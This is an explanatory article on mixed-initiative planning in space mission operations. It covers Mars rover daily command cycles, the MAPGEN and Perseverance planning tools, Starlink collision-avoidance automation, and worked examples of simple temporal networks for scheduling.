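# Mixed-initiative planning and shared human and machine control in space mission operations

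## Spacecraft operations and the meaning of shared control

In mixed-initiative planning, people and software both contribute decisions to one plan, and either can change it. In space mission operations, the work of running a spacecraft after launch, the plan is typically a schedule of when to take pictures, drive, transmit, and switch off to save power over the coming day. Mission staff traditionally wrote these schedules themselves and used software mainly to simulate them and check them for rule violations. For Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers that NASA landed on Mars in January 2004, software also built parts of the schedule, and staff could direct it and rearrange or discard what it produced.

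Shared control is a broader idea than mixed-initiative planning. It covers any arrangement in which people and machines each make some of the decisions about what a spacecraft does, from an astronaut taking over from an autopilot to a rover reordering its afternoon activities within limits sent from Earth. The daily routine of a Mars rover shows clearly where those decisions arise, because it is slow and most of it happens on Earth.

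### One command cycle of a Mars rover

*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the cycle that the Spirit and Opportunity teams followed. The mission's designers arranged communications so that the teams could send each rover new commands every sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 39 minutes.

Each cycle began when data from the previous sol reached Earth, either directly from the rover or through a satellite orbiting Mars. Engineers used the data to determine the rover's condition and surroundings. If the rover had stopped short of its target or had less battery charge than expected, the team had to plan different activities for the day than it had hoped.

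Scientists then chose their objectives for the next sol based on the new data and the mission's longer-term plan. At this point they had only a rough idea of how much energy, time and data volume the rover could spare. The mission therefore encouraged them to ask for more than the rover could do, so that the final plan would leave nothing unused. As a result, somebody later in the planning process had to decide which requests to drop.

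That work was the job of the Tactical Activity Planner, a member of the operations staff who merged the scientists' requests with the engineers' own needs, such as testing how a particular heater warmed a motor. The planner produced an activity plan, which lists the activities a spacecraft is to perform, with their times, resources and constraints. For example, a plan might include keeping the panoramic camera's heater on for 25 minutes from 8:00 and taking the photograph that needed the warm camera.

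Every activity plan has to obey the flight rules, which are written limits on how people may operate a spacecraft. On these rovers, a flight rule could forbid moving the robotic arm while the rover was driving. Scientists added conditions that applied only to that day's work. For instance, they might want several measurements of how much light the atmosphere blocked, taken at least 30 minutes apart. All of these activities shared limited power from solar panels and a battery, and the onboard computer drew so much of it that the team used the computer sparingly.

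The planner then took the finished plan to an approval meeting, which served as a safety check. Scientists and mission specialists criticised the plan and, if all went well, accepted it with small changes. The planner had to understand the plan well enough to defend it and sign off on its validity, whether a person or the software had placed each activity.

The rover could not run an approved plan directly, so the team turned it into command sequences, the low-level commands that carry out an activity plan. For example, "photograph the rock at ten" might become instructions to point the mast, set the exposure and store the image. Staff validated the sequences, packaged them and sent them to Mars, and the rover carried them out while the team waited for the next batch of data.

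During the rovers' planned mission, all of this had to fit into 19.5 hours. Bresina and colleagues attribute the time pressure to a conflict between waiting for the latest information about the rover and finishing in time to send commands. The Martian day made the schedule harder for the team, because people who keep to the rover's clock start work about 40 minutes later each Earth day, and their start time moves through all 24 hours in a little over five weeks.

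### Why nobody steers a Mars rover by hand

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so their delay is usually negligible on Earth but significant in space. A signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. It takes about 3 minutes to reach Mars when the two planets are closest and about 22 minutes when they are farthest apart. To see the effect of a command, an operator has to wait for signals to travel both ways, so the delay is at least twice as long, or under 3 seconds for the Moon and between 6 and 44 minutes for Mars.

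Steering a rover on the Moon from Earth is awkward but possible. Soviet crews drove the two Lunokhod rovers this way in the early 1970s, using television pictures. The method fails on Mars because signals take too long to arrive. Suppose a rover is moving at one centimetre a second and signals take 20 minutes each way. If its camera shows a ditch ahead and an operator orders it to stop the instant the picture reaches Earth, the rover will travel another 24 metres before the order arrives.

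Besides the delay, operators have no continuous link to Mars. Bresina and colleagues note that the chances to communicate depended on each rover's landing site, the orbits of the relay satellites and the schedule of the Deep Space Network, NASA's large antennas for communicating with distant spacecraft. A team may get a few short windows in a sol. People must plan the rover's actions between those windows in advance or leave them to its onboard software. Spirit and Opportunity could do a little on their own, including a limited ability to avoid obstacles.

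The same isolation explains safe mode, a protective state in which a spacecraft stops its planned work, runs only essential functions and waits for instructions from the ground. If a fault occurs when nobody on Earth can respond, the cautious course is to do very little until somebody can. Safe mode delays science, because engineers have to find out what happened and decide how to resume. A faulty plan may lose several sols, while an overcautious one wastes only part of a sol, which is one reason mission teams put a proposed plan through so many checks before transmitting it.

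### What mixed-initiative planning means

The term "mixed-initiative planning" took shape in the 1990s among researchers building planning software for uses other than spaceflight. Bresina and colleagues trace the idea to a 1996 chapter by Mark Burstein and Drew McDermott on the problems of developing such systems, and they summarise its purpose as having a human user and an automated system collaborate to build a good plan. In the same year, Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996) described in *TRAINS-95* a prototype assistant for military command and logistics, fields in which they thought a person and a computer had to work closely together on problems neither could handle alone.

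A broader definition followed in 1999 in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of short essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues. Marti Hearst introduced the essays after a public quarrel between researchers who wanted software agents to take over users' chores entirely and researchers who wanted users to keep control through better graphical displays. She presented mixed-initiative interaction as a possible way past the quarrel. She described it as a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most suitable time. Her example was AIDE, a program that helped people explore data with a statistics package. It suggested what to do next and also followed the user's guidance.

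James Allen went further in his own essay, writing that in the most general case the parties' roles are "opportunistically negotiated between them as the problem is being solved" (quoted in Jiang and Arkin, 2015). This requires software that can determine when it is better placed to decide than the human and then take the lead, which few planning tools of any kind do.

A narrower definition, from Arthur Kirkpatrick, Bistra Dilkina and William Havens, fits spacecraft better. Their paper, in the proceedings edited by Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan (2005), *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, concerns optimisation, the search for the best solution among a great many combinations. They define a mixed-initiative system as one in which the user and the system make interleaved contributions that differ in kind and converge on a solution to a single problem. This definition does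 not require negotiation. A team can decide in advance that the software handles the combinations and the person handles whatever the software's model leaves out.

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a program work on the same unfinished plan, and each has to cope with changes the other has made. A program that simulates a finished plan and flags every broken flight rule is useful but does not qualify, because it contributes no decisions and a person still has to make every repair. Neither does a classic automatic planner, because the operator contributes nothing after entering the goals and starting it. MAPGEN, the planning software for Spirit and Opportunity, qualifies even though, as Bresina and colleagues point out, it never actively asked its user for help.

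Kirkpatrick and his co-authors also listed features of a job that create particular needs in a mixed-initiative system, and rover planning has most of them. Some of what matters is hard to model, so people must be able to add constraints and ask for a revised solution. The operator answers to others for the result, so the software should make it easier to explain. The stakes are high, so the solution needs close scrutiny and final human approval. The rover teams' approval meeting provides that scrutiny and approval, and it makes the need for explanation especially strong.

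The term is used loosely, which makes the evidence harder to weigh. Kirkpatrick and his co-authors warned that general statements about mixed-initiative systems may hold for only some of them, and complained that researchers lacked agreed measures of success. The workshop's organisers added that, as of 2005, few successful systems had reached actual use. Results from a laboratory scheduling game or a rescue robot may not apply to a rover team working to a deadline.

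### Task, control and awareness

In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, Bresina and Morris (2007) organised their account of the Mars rover experience around task, control and awareness. These are the first three of seven aspects that Tecuci, Boicu and Cox (2007) proposed for comparing mixed-initiative systems in *Seven Aspects of Mixed-Initiative Reasoning*; the others are communication, personalisation, architecture and evaluation. Task, control and awareness matter most for dividing authority.

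In shared control, the question of task is who does which part of the work. On Spirit and Opportunity, the software kept track of the constraints, a tedious job in which one change can disturb many other activities. The human planner guided how the plan was built and judged its quality. The work was divided this way because the mission could not, in practice, write down everything that made one plan better than another. Scientists had preferences about which observations they would least mind losing, and those preferences depended on what they had seen that morning.

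Control concerns who starts a piece of work, who can interrupt it and whose choice stands when the person and the software conflict. This can vary between tasks within one system. The rover planners' software continuously enforced constraints in the background, but it built new parts of the plan only when the planner told it to. The planner therefore held the initiative over what went into the plan, while the software limited where those parts could go.

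Awareness concerns what each party knows of the other's work. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Horvitz (2007) borrowed from the psychology of conversation the idea that people who work together need a common understanding of the situation, the goal, and what each will contribute and when. They build this understanding as they work, through a process psychologists call grounding. Human colleagues do much of this without noticing, but a person and a program have no such habit, so designers have to supply the means.

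Either the person or the machine can lack information about what the other has done. In *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (1997), Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center studied robots that worked alone for parts of a task and under direct human control for the rest. When the robot resumed, it had no record of what the person had changed in the surroundings or which steps they had completed, so it might reach for a tool that was no longer there. The rover planner faced the reverse problem at the approval meeting, where colleagues could ask why an activity was scheduled for a certain hour, and the reason might be a choice the software had made. Awareness here covers both the operator's situational awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what a system is doing and will do next, and what the machine can register about the person.

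### Adjustable autonomy and supervisory control

Two other terms often appear alongside mixed-initiative planning. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, lists all three among the approaches proposed for making people and machines work together more like a team. The three approaches overlap in practice but address different questions.

Adjustable autonomy is a design in which the share of decisions left to the machine can change during operation. Researchers often grade that share on a scale of levels of automation. For example, a crew on a long voyage may have a life-support system that normally runs itself. If a pump fails in a way the designers did not foresee, the crew may want to set some valves by hand, leave the rest automatic, and return everything to automatic control after the repair. This is adjustable autonomy even if the crew and the system never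 build a plan together.

In mixed-initiative planning, by contrast, people and software work on a plan together, and the boundary between human and machine control may not move for years. A rover team can build every sol's schedule with its software and then send the rover a fixed sequence that leaves it almost no choices. A spacecraft could also receive a plan written entirely by people and still have wide freedom, adjustable from the ground, in how to carry it out.

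In supervisory control, a person gives a machine its goals, monitors its progress and intervenes when something goes wrong, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. An astronaut who watches an automatic docking, ready to take over, is a supervisor in this sense, even if they had no part in planning the approach.

Supervision depends on learning of a problem in time to act. An astronaut aboard a docking spacecraft can intervene within seconds, but a rover team on Earth learns of trouble on Mars minutes later at best, and often not until the next relay satellite passes over the rover. The team can still supervise, but it has to do most of its intervening beforehand, by writing limits into the commands and specifying when the rover should stop.

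## Why missions moved away from plans built by hand

A Mars rover team has to plan most of a sol's events before the rover acts, so the time people take to write and check a plan limits what the mission can do. NASA's teams have cut that time by more than half since 2004. Over the same period, the rovers have become more complicated, and satellite operators have taken on fleets of thousands. These pressures made it hard to keep building every plan by hand, though missions still needed people.

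### Less time and fewer teams

The Spirit and Opportunity teams had 19.5 hours for each command cycle. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that two operations teams at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California that runs the rovers, worked on each cycle in eight-hour shifts, or 16 hours in all. They did this when Spirit and Opportunity landed, and again when Curiosity landed in 2012. The longer figure probably includes parts of the cycle outside those shifts. By 2020, a single team could plan Curiosity's day in seven hours.

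Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, needed an even faster routine. It shares most of its hardware with Curiosity but also has to collect and store rock samples, so it had to get more done each sol. The mission's 2018 plan called for a five-hour timeline from landing day because the science campaign could not meet all its goals otherwise. The mission also lacked the people and training for a 16-hour timeline, which managers had learned to avoid on earlier rovers.

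The team has not reached five hours. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 6.5 hours as of November 2024. By then the team had used the rover's onboard planner for 204 planning cycles. That average is only half an hour shorter than what Curiosity's team managed in 2020 without an onboard scheduler. Most of the time saved since 2004 therefore came from changes on the ground, presumably practice and better tools, rather than from handing decisions to the rover.

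A cycle that fits into one shift needs half as many teams, and labour is a large part of the cost of operating an old spacecraft. Moffi and colleagues say that automated planning on the ground reduced operations effort for the Earth Observing-1 satellite and for three instruments on the International Space Station, but they don't quantify the reduction. A small staff also has little spare capacity. Hazelrig and colleagues describe a Perseverance systems engineering group so small that nobody could stand in for it.

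### More requests than a rover can fit, and 800 rules

The deliberate surplus of requests made the plans harder to build, which made the long hours more of a problem. *Activity Planning for the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues, 2004) explains that the aim was to choose the requests that would achieve as much science as possible. With 20 optional observations, there are 2²⁰ possible selections, more than a million, before anyone considers order or timing. An experienced planner can dismiss nearly all of them at a glance, but cannot establish in an afternoon that no better selection exists.

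The activities the planner selects must also obey the flight rules. Hazelrig and colleagues report that Perseverance had about 800 rules and that software checked about 60 of them when the rover landed. Staff checked the rest largely by hand, and each team used its own methods. Many rules presumably do not apply to a given day's plan, but somebody has to know which ones do. Any late change to the plan can also invalidate a completed check, so manual checking discourages teams from trying small improvements in the last hour.

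### Fleets too large to plan by hand

A rover team looks after one vehicle, while the operator of a satellite constellation, a fleet that provides a single service, may look after thousands. According to Infobae's *Así esquiva Starlink la basura espacial* (2026), SpaceX's Starlink internet constellation had passed 10,000 satellites by June 2026, out of about 16,000 working satellites in Earth orbit.

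Starlink satellites regularly fire their thrusters to avoid debris and each other. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) reports 50,666 such manoeuvres in the six months to November 2024 and 144,404 in the following six. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) reports more than 355,000 in the year to May 2026. Of these, 207,152 took place in the second half of the year, an average of one every 76 seconds.

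Some of the long-term rise in collision avoidance manoeuvres comes from greater caution rather than heavier traffic. In a filing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses Starlink, SpaceX states that a satellite now moves when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. The industry standard is 1 in 10,000, over 300 times higher. Teslarati's *SpaceX reports Starlink satellites make 275 collision avoidance maneuvers daily* quotes Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, who said that manoeuvres had earlier doubled to about 50,000 in the six months to May 2024. He estimated that there would have been only 25,000 if SpaceX had not changed its threshold. That is still about 137 a day, a lot for people to plan one at a time.

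The monitoring workload will probably grow faster than the number of satellites. Infobae quotes Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international association for space safety, as saying that doubling the satellites in an orbital band roughly quadruples the pairs to monitor. With 10,000 satellites in one band, there would be about 50 million pairs, and with 20,000 there would be about 200 million. SpaceX expects Starlink to exceed a million manoeuvres a year from 2030. Gough (2026), in *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX has also won approval for Starmind, a system of AI satellites that would add a million spacecraft.

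### Why software did not simply take over

*Mixed-Initiative Planning for Space Exploration Missions* explains why letting software write the whole plan tends to fail, even though software can search through combinations and check rules far faster than people can. While building CMMD, a planning tool for crewed missions, Kichkaylo, vanBuskirk and colleagues noticed that experts did not find a computer's answer convincing enough to stake lives on it. The experts trusted their own work more, even when they had produced only a main plan and a backup and the computer had searched thousands of alternatives.

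Part of the trouble is that somebody has to approve the plan and answer for it. A rover's Tactical Activity Planner has to defend each day's plan to colleagues, and in human spaceflight a flight director makes the final decision when specialists disagree. Kichkaylo and colleagues think that an explanation printed by the software with the finished plan comes too late, because by then the plan is too complicated for anyone to follow and there is no time left to act on an objection. People who have watched the plan take shape and tried some of the alternatives are much better able to vouch for it.

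A second difficulty is that nobody has written down everything that makes a plan good. Suppose the rules require an airlock check no more than a day before a spacewalk, and the schedule already includes a check for another job. Using the existing check saves work but ties the spacewalk to the timing of that job. Adding a second check takes longer but lets either job be rescheduled without affecting the other. The better choice depends on how likely each job is to slip, which an experienced planner may judge well without being able to give a formula. In the CMMD design, the rules therefore produce both options, and the user can compare them or have the software choose.

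The written rules are also incomplete because crewed missions keep adding new equipment and one-off activities, and because experts sometimes waive a rule after considering the alternatives. A program can apply a rule without fail, but deciding when to waive it requires knowing why it exists.

Finally, people have to give planning software its goals. When the group developing Perseverance's planner discussed replacing people with autonomy, Hazelrig and colleagues recorded one reply as "Have to have someone to put intent into the system." An algorithm can find the plan that scores highest on a stated objective, but scientists have to decide which rock matters more, and engineers have to decide how much risk it is worth. Hazelrig and colleagues add that operators generally know what they want. But operators are used to adjusting the plan as they go, so it is difficult to get them to state what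 they want at the start, in a form the software can use.

These arguments count more against software that excludes people than against automation in general. Kichkaylo and colleagues concluded that planners needed a tool they could switch between manual and automatic modes, so that each user could decide how much to trust it.

### The case for planning by hand

Some engineers would keep the software in a minor role. Their case is most persuasive for operations that a mission performs once and cannot undo, such as a spacewalk to repair a cooling system or the engine burn that puts a probe into orbit around another planet. Planning these operations quickly has little value because their dates are known long in advance. Planning for a six-month stay on the space station, for example, starts 12 to 18 months before launch, which gives specialists time to examine every step and argue about what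 might go wrong.

A planner also depends on the accuracy of its model, which is least reliable for events that have never happened. A thousand routine photographs scheduled by software are little evidence of how it would handle the first use of a new drill. Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, similarly describes AI models as excellent at processing large amounts of data but poor at adjusting to unprecedented events, and concludes that human experts should make the final decisions. This is a judgement rather than a test result, but it deserves weight because a mistake in an orbital insertion can lose the spacecraft rather than a single photograph.

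The argument's weakness is that people can apply it to almost anything that makes them nervous. Hazelrig and colleagues recall being told that Perseverance would never collect samples under its onboard planner because the work was too complex and risky. The rover collected its first sample that way one week after the planner entered service. The planner was especially useful on drilling days because the energy it saved shortened the wait before the next attempt. The episode shows that an irreversible operation can contain decisions, such as when to switch on a heater, that are safe to automate. It does not refute the case for hand-built plans, because people on Earth still wrote the drilling commands and the planner decided when to run them.

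### The case for spacecraft that run themselves

The opposite view is that people are the bottleneck. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, writes that rovers, dense constellations and future crewed missions to deep space often exceed what continuous human oversight can manage. Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, expects constellations to become steadily harder for human operators to run, and asks whether the space industry will let AI help. On this view, requiring a person to approve each action adds delay but little safety. The operator works from old data, while the spacecraft has current readings of its own temperature and battery charge. An operator who faces hundreds of near-identical decisions a day will also soon approve them without looking.

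Moffi and colleagues use the term "lights-out" for planning that runs with no operator involved. Collision avoidance is well suited to it because the decisions are frequent, similar and depend mostly on one number, the probability of a collision. Moving when there was no danger wastes a little fuel, while failing to move when there was danger can destroy a satellite, so engineers can set a low threshold for moving and accept many unnecessary manoeuvres. Starlink satellites already move automatically, without waiting to coordinate with the other object's operator.

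Even here, people supplied the intent by choosing the threshold, and automation cannot settle whether the total risk is acceptable. Lewis told Space.com, in remarks that Infobae repeated, that a manoeuvre reduces the chance of a collision to about one in a million, which is negligible for one manoeuvre but not across a million. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision in a million manoeuvres is about 63%. Putting people back in charge of each manoeuvre would not lower the total risk, but regulators could lower it by licensing fewer satellites.

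Each argument therefore holds for a different kind of work. Planning by hand suits decisions that are rare, final and hard to express as a score, while self-running spacecraft are better suited to frequent, similar decisions where an error in one direction does little harm. A rover's daily plan falls between the two. The team makes one about every sol, too often to spend months studying each, but each plan depends on what the rover has just found, and the scientists may have formed their reasons for preferring one observation to another only a few hours earlier.

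### From APGEN to Perseverance's planner

Mars missions adopted planning software unevenly, starting with APGEN, a JPL program in which people laid out activities and tracked the resources those activities would use. For Spirit and Opportunity, engineers combined APGEN with EUROPA 2, a planning engine from NASA's Ames Research Center. The result, MAPGEN, could schedule activities automatically while respecting their constraints, and operators used it for most of the mission.

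The next lander, Phoenix, landed in 2008 and stayed in one place. It used a new interface for its scientists and APGEN's own scheduler, which followed set procedures, instead of building on that engine. The interface was an early version of MSLICE, the tool that Curiosity's team uses. Bresina and Morris note that lessons from MAPGEN also influenced MSLICE, and Hazelrig and colleagues say that its developers added a feature named Plan Advisor in response to feedback from the earlier rovers. Curiosity's operators can state constraints in MSLICE and let them shape the schedule, but they do so only occasionally.

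Managers were even slower to accept rovers scheduling their own activities. In 2007, engineers proposed two onboard programs for Spirit and Opportunity. The mission approved AEGIS, which picks rocks for the instruments to examine, and turned down CASPER, which would have scheduled activities. Curiosity's designers considered an onboard scheduler but left it out.

Perseverance's designers planned for an onboard planner from the start, and they set aside most of Curiosity's surface tools to build a ground system around it. This was risky. Four months before landing, packaging a set of commands for transmission still took more than two hours per attempt, and the mission hoped to finish all its planning in five hours. At landing, the team had both a traditional way of commanding the rover and the new one, and it used the traditional one at first. In COCPIT, the new planning interface, operators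 could state constraints in either mode, and a program named Copilot built schedules on the ground. The team began planning by constraints on 25 August 2023 and first used the onboard planner on 5 October, so operators had about six weeks to practise writing constraints before the rover acted on them.

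## How people and software build a rover's daily plan together

Perseverance's team began planning by constraints in 2023, but the Spirit and Opportunity teams had done so since 2004 with MAPGEN, the Mixed-initiative Activity Plan GENerator. They gave each activity a time and told the software how activities depended on one another. When the operator moved an activity, the software moved others as far as necessary to preserve those dependencies, so the operator did not have to recheck them all after each change.

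The calculation behind this is simple enough to do by hand for a plan with three or four activities. It explains why the software allowed some changes and blocked others, and why choosing the order of two activities is much harder than adjusting their times.

### The parts of MAPGEN

Bresina and colleagues report that MAPGEN's developers had to use APGEN as the front end as one condition of bringing their methods into the mission. APGEN stores each activity at a specific time and simulates the plan from start to finish to calculate its effects. These range from simple states, such as whether a camera is on, to quantities such as battery charge. Before a mission, engineers write an "adaptation" for APGEN that defines the types of activity, how to calculate each resource, and which combinations break a rule.

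*MAPGEN Planner*, a paper Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues wrote before the landings, describes how people typically used APGEN alone. The program flagged broken flight rules, and people repaired the plan themselves. APGEN could not help with the repairs because it had no record of how one activity's time depended on another's. If an operator moved a photograph an hour earlier to solve a power problem, the heating required beforehand stayed at its old time until the operator moved that too.

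EUROPA added relations that APGEN lacked. In APGEN, a heater that runs for 25 minutes from 8:00 is an entry at a fixed time. EUROPA treats the heater's start, end, duration and state as separate variables and records the constraints that connect them. It can leave the start open and still require the end to come 25 minutes later. It also holds rules about what each activity needs. A rule might require the camera to be on and warm before any picture. When an operator asks for a picture, EUROPA can add the activities that turn on and warm the camera.

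APGEN and EUROPA had separate databases, and a program called the synchroniser kept them consistent. A change could begin in either one. If the operator dragged an activity in APGEN, the synchroniser passed the new time to EUROPA. If EUROPA then moved other activities, the synchroniser passed their new times back to APGEN, so the operator saw the result and could simulate its effect on power.

APGEN's screens provided no convenient way to enter a constraint relating two activities, so the developers also wrote a separate program, the Constraint Editor. It read in the activity plan and let users add, change or delete constraints on it. MAPGEN then used the updated constraints in its reasoning.

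Together, these parts let an operator learn about a mistake earlier. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a picture that the rover has to take between 10:10 and 10:30. With passive checking, an operator can put the picture at 11:00 and receives a warning later. With active enforcement, the picture stops at the end of the permitted interval as the operator drags it, so the operator finds the limit before building anything else on a time that will not work.

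### Where the constraints come from

MAPGEN worked with constraints from three sources. Model constraints come from the engineers' description of the rover and hold every sol. Some are definitions, such as how an activity relates to its smaller steps, and others are flight rules that prohibit two activities from overlapping. In an example from Ai-Chang and colleagues, any drive requires the onboard computer to be on.

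Daily constraints are conditions that scientists add for a single sol, and users enter them in the Constraint Editor. For example, the rover may have to reach a certain large rock by 13:30 local Mars time, or take two measurements within ten minutes of each other. Scientists use these constraints to specify what makes an observation scientifically useful. The developers could not build them into the model because nobody could foresee how the scientists' needs would vary.

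Expedient constraints come from the software's choices. For instance, the flight rule against moving the arm during a drive doesn't specify which must happen first, so the software has to choose. If it puts the drive first, it adds the constraint that the arm movement starts after the drive ends. Nobody on the mission asked for that order, and the reverse might work equally well.

The type of constraint affects what an operator should be able to override. Breaking a model constraint may endanger the rover, and breaking a daily constraint may make a measurement worthless. Breaking an expedient constraint does no harm if another order of activities also satisfies the rules. On the screen, however, an activity stops moving in the same way whichever type of constraint blocks it.

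### Time as a network of gaps

Once the software has settled the order of activities that may not overlap, the remaining time constraints form a simple temporal network. This is a set of time points linked by minimum and maximum separations. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, set out the theory that MAPGEN uses. Each constraint has the form

a ≤ t_j − t_i ≤ b

where t_i and t_j are two time points, such as the starts of two activities, and a and b are the smallest and largest permitted gaps between them. If one gap has no upper limit, b is infinite.

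An invented plan shows how such a network behaves. The rover has a window of 180 minutes, from minute 0 to minute 180, and three activities to fit into it:

- Heating, H, takes 25 minutes.
- A panorama, P, takes 40 minutes and has to start between 0 and 10 minutes after H ends.
- A measurement, A, takes 10 minutes and has to start at least 30 minutes after P ends.

Because the durations are fixed, the three start times are enough to describe the schedule. P has to start between 25 and 35 minutes after H starts, so 25 ≤ P − H ≤ 35. A has to start at least 70 minutes after P starts, allowing 40 minutes for the panorama and 30 for the wait, so A − P ≥ 70. H cannot start before 0, and A has to start by 170 to finish inside the window.

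Together, these constraints limit when H, P and A can start. A can start no later than 170, so P can start no later than 100, and H no later than 75. H can start no earlier than 0, so P can start no earlier than 25, and A no earlier than 95. The possible start times are therefore 0–75 for H, 25–100 for P and 95–170 for A.

A flexible plan keeps these ranges instead of one fixed time for each activity, so it represents a set of schedules. But not every combination of start times within the ranges is valid. H can start at 75 and P can start at 25, but not in the same schedule, because the panorama would begin before the heating.

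### Finding the ranges with a graph

A real plan has far too many constraints for anyone to trace this way, so the software turns the network into a distance graph. It splits each constraint into two upper limits, which for H and P are P − H ≤ 35 and H − P ≤ −25. Each limit becomes a weighted arrow, so the arrow from H to P has weight 35 and the arrow from P to H has weight −25. An extra point, Z, marks minute 0.

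Adding the weights along a path of arrows combines their limits. The arrow from Z to A has weight 170, because A can start no later than 170. The arrow from A to P has weight −70, so P can start no later than 170 − 70 = 100. There is also a direct arrow from Z to P with weight 140, because the 40-minute panorama has to finish by 180, but the limit of 100 is tighter. The shortest path from Z to an activity therefore gives its latest start, and the shortest path from the activity back to Z, with the sign reversed, gives its earliest. From A, the path back through P and H adds up to −70 − 25 + 0 = −95, so A can start no earlier than 95.

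Bresina and colleagues name the Bellman-Ford algorithm as the way to check such a network. To find the shortest paths from one point, it starts with a rough limit for each time point, then repeatedly goes through all the arrows and lowers a limit wherever an arrow gives a smaller one. In the example, the window alone gives latest starts of 155 for H, 140 for P and 170 for A. The arrow from A lowers P's limit to 100, and the arrow from P then lowers H's limit to 75. No other arrow lowers a limit, so the latest starts are 75 for H, 100 for P and 170 for A. Running the algorithm again with the arrows reversed gives the earliest starts.

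A path that visits no point twice has at most one arrow fewer than there are points, so three passes are enough for four points. If a fourth pass still lowers a limit, the graph contains a negative cycle, a loop of arrows whose weights add up to less than zero. Each trip around the loop lowers the limit further, without end.

A negative cycle means that no schedule exists. Suppose the team shortens the window to 100 minutes because a relay satellite will pass overhead earlier. A now has to start by 90, and the loop from Z to A to P to H and back to Z adds up to 90 − 70 − 25 + 0 = −5. Written as inequalities, the four arrows are

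A − Z ≤ 90

P − A ≤ −70

H − P ≤ −25

Z − H ≤ 0

The left sides add up to 0 because every time point cancels, and the right sides add up to −5. Together the constraints require 0 ≤ −5, which no choice of times can satisfy. A cannot start before 95 but must start by 90, so the plan is five minutes too long. The constraints around the loop form a nogood, a set that cannot all hold together, and MAPGEN could display that set as an explanation.

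Dechter and colleagues also prove the converse, that a valid schedule exists if the graph has no negative cycle. Giving every time point its latest permitted time produces one such schedule, which in the original 180-minute window puts H at 75, P at 100 and A at 170. Giving every point its earliest time produces another, with H at 0, P at 25 and A at 95. They also prove that any time within an activity's range belongs to at least one valid schedule. An operator who chooses such a time can therefore still complete a valid schedule, provided that the software then updates the ranges of the other activities.

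The check is fast enough to run while somebody is editing. A plan with 200 time points and 1,000 arrows needs at most about 200,000 comparisons, which take a computer a fraction of a second. Dechter and colleagues used the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest path between every pair of points. Its running time is proportional to the cube of the number of points, so 200 points take about 8 million steps. The extra work gives the permitted gap between any two activities as well as the range of each. In their review *Simple Temporal Networks*, Hunsberger and Posenato (2021) note that most applications add constraints gradually, and that researchers have developed methods that check consistency as each one arrives.

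The network covers only time. A schedule can meet every timing constraint and still drain the battery, so the team also needed APGEN's simulation of resources. Before the landings, Ai-Chang and colleagues described a way for MAPGEN to repair such problems by testing possible changes, which could include adding an activity that freed up a resource, and keeping those that helped.

The basic network also assumes that people or software can choose how long every activity takes, which is not quite true of a drive over unfamiliar ground. Hunsberger and Posenato describe an extension for activities with uncertain durations. Another option is to let the rover adjust its schedule as events unfold, as Perseverance's onboard planner does.

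### Dragging an activity

MAPGEN used the ranges when an operator dragged an activity to another time, which Bresina and colleagues call a constrained move. During the drag, the software kept the activity within its permitted range. When the operator let go, the software fixed the activity at the chosen time and adjusted any dependent activities to produce a valid schedule.

Suppose the screen shows the earliest schedule, with H at 0, P at 25 and A at 95. The operator drags P to 60, perhaps because the light will be better. The move is legal because it is within P's range of 25–100, but the other two activities must now move too, with H starting between 25 and 35 and A between 130 and 170.

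Any pair of times from those ranges would give a valid schedule. The software could put H at 35 and A at 170, but that would move both further than the operator's change requires. MAPGEN instead chose the schedule closest to the previous one, which here moves H from 0 to 25 and A from 95 to 130.

In the approach that Bresina and colleagues call minimal perturbation, the software keeps a reference schedule of activity times from before the latest change and looks for the valid schedule closest to it. After each change, it updates the reference to match the new plan. An activity therefore stays, through later edits, at the time the operator chose, unless a constraint forces it to move or the operator moves it again.

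The rule keeps each step small, but it does not make edits reversible. If the operator later drags P back to 25 as a separate move, H has to return to 0 because it must start at least 25 minutes before P. A only has to start at 95 or later, so the rule leaves it at 130, and the operator does not get the original plan back.

The reference schedule did not have to be valid, so operators could sketch a rough plan and ask the software to complete it. They made this sketch in the "hopper", the area where MAPGEN kept requested activities that were not yet in the plan. The software would then look for a valid plan close to the sketch and work out the exact times.

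Minimal perturbation reduces unwanted changes but cannot rule them out. Some users wanted to keep certain activities or a stretch of the day fixed, but MAPGEN gave them no way to specify this. For example, an operator who had just agreed on the morning's activities with a group of scientists might want to ensure that those activities didn't change.

### Adding a drive that may not overlap the panorama

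The calculation becomes harder if two activities must not overlap. Suppose the team adds a 50-minute drive, D, to the same 180-minute window, and a flight rule forbids driving while the rover takes the panorama. Either D must start at least 40 minutes after P starts, or P must start at least 50 minutes after D starts. A simple temporal network allows only one continuous range for the gap between two time points, so it cannot represent this choice. The software has to choose an order first, and each order gives different ranges.

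| Activity | Permitted starts before adding D | With P before D | With D before P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, H | 0–75 | 0–65 | 15–75 |
| Panorama, P | 25–100 | 25–90 | 50–100 |
| Measurement, A | 95–170 | 95–170 | 120–170 |
| Drive, D | not in the plan | 65–130 | 0–50 |

One network cannot cover both orders because the drive's possible start times fall into two separate ranges. D can start at 50 or 65 but not at 60. If D started at 60, P would have to start either by 20, before its heating could finish, or at 110 or later, too late for the measurement that follows.

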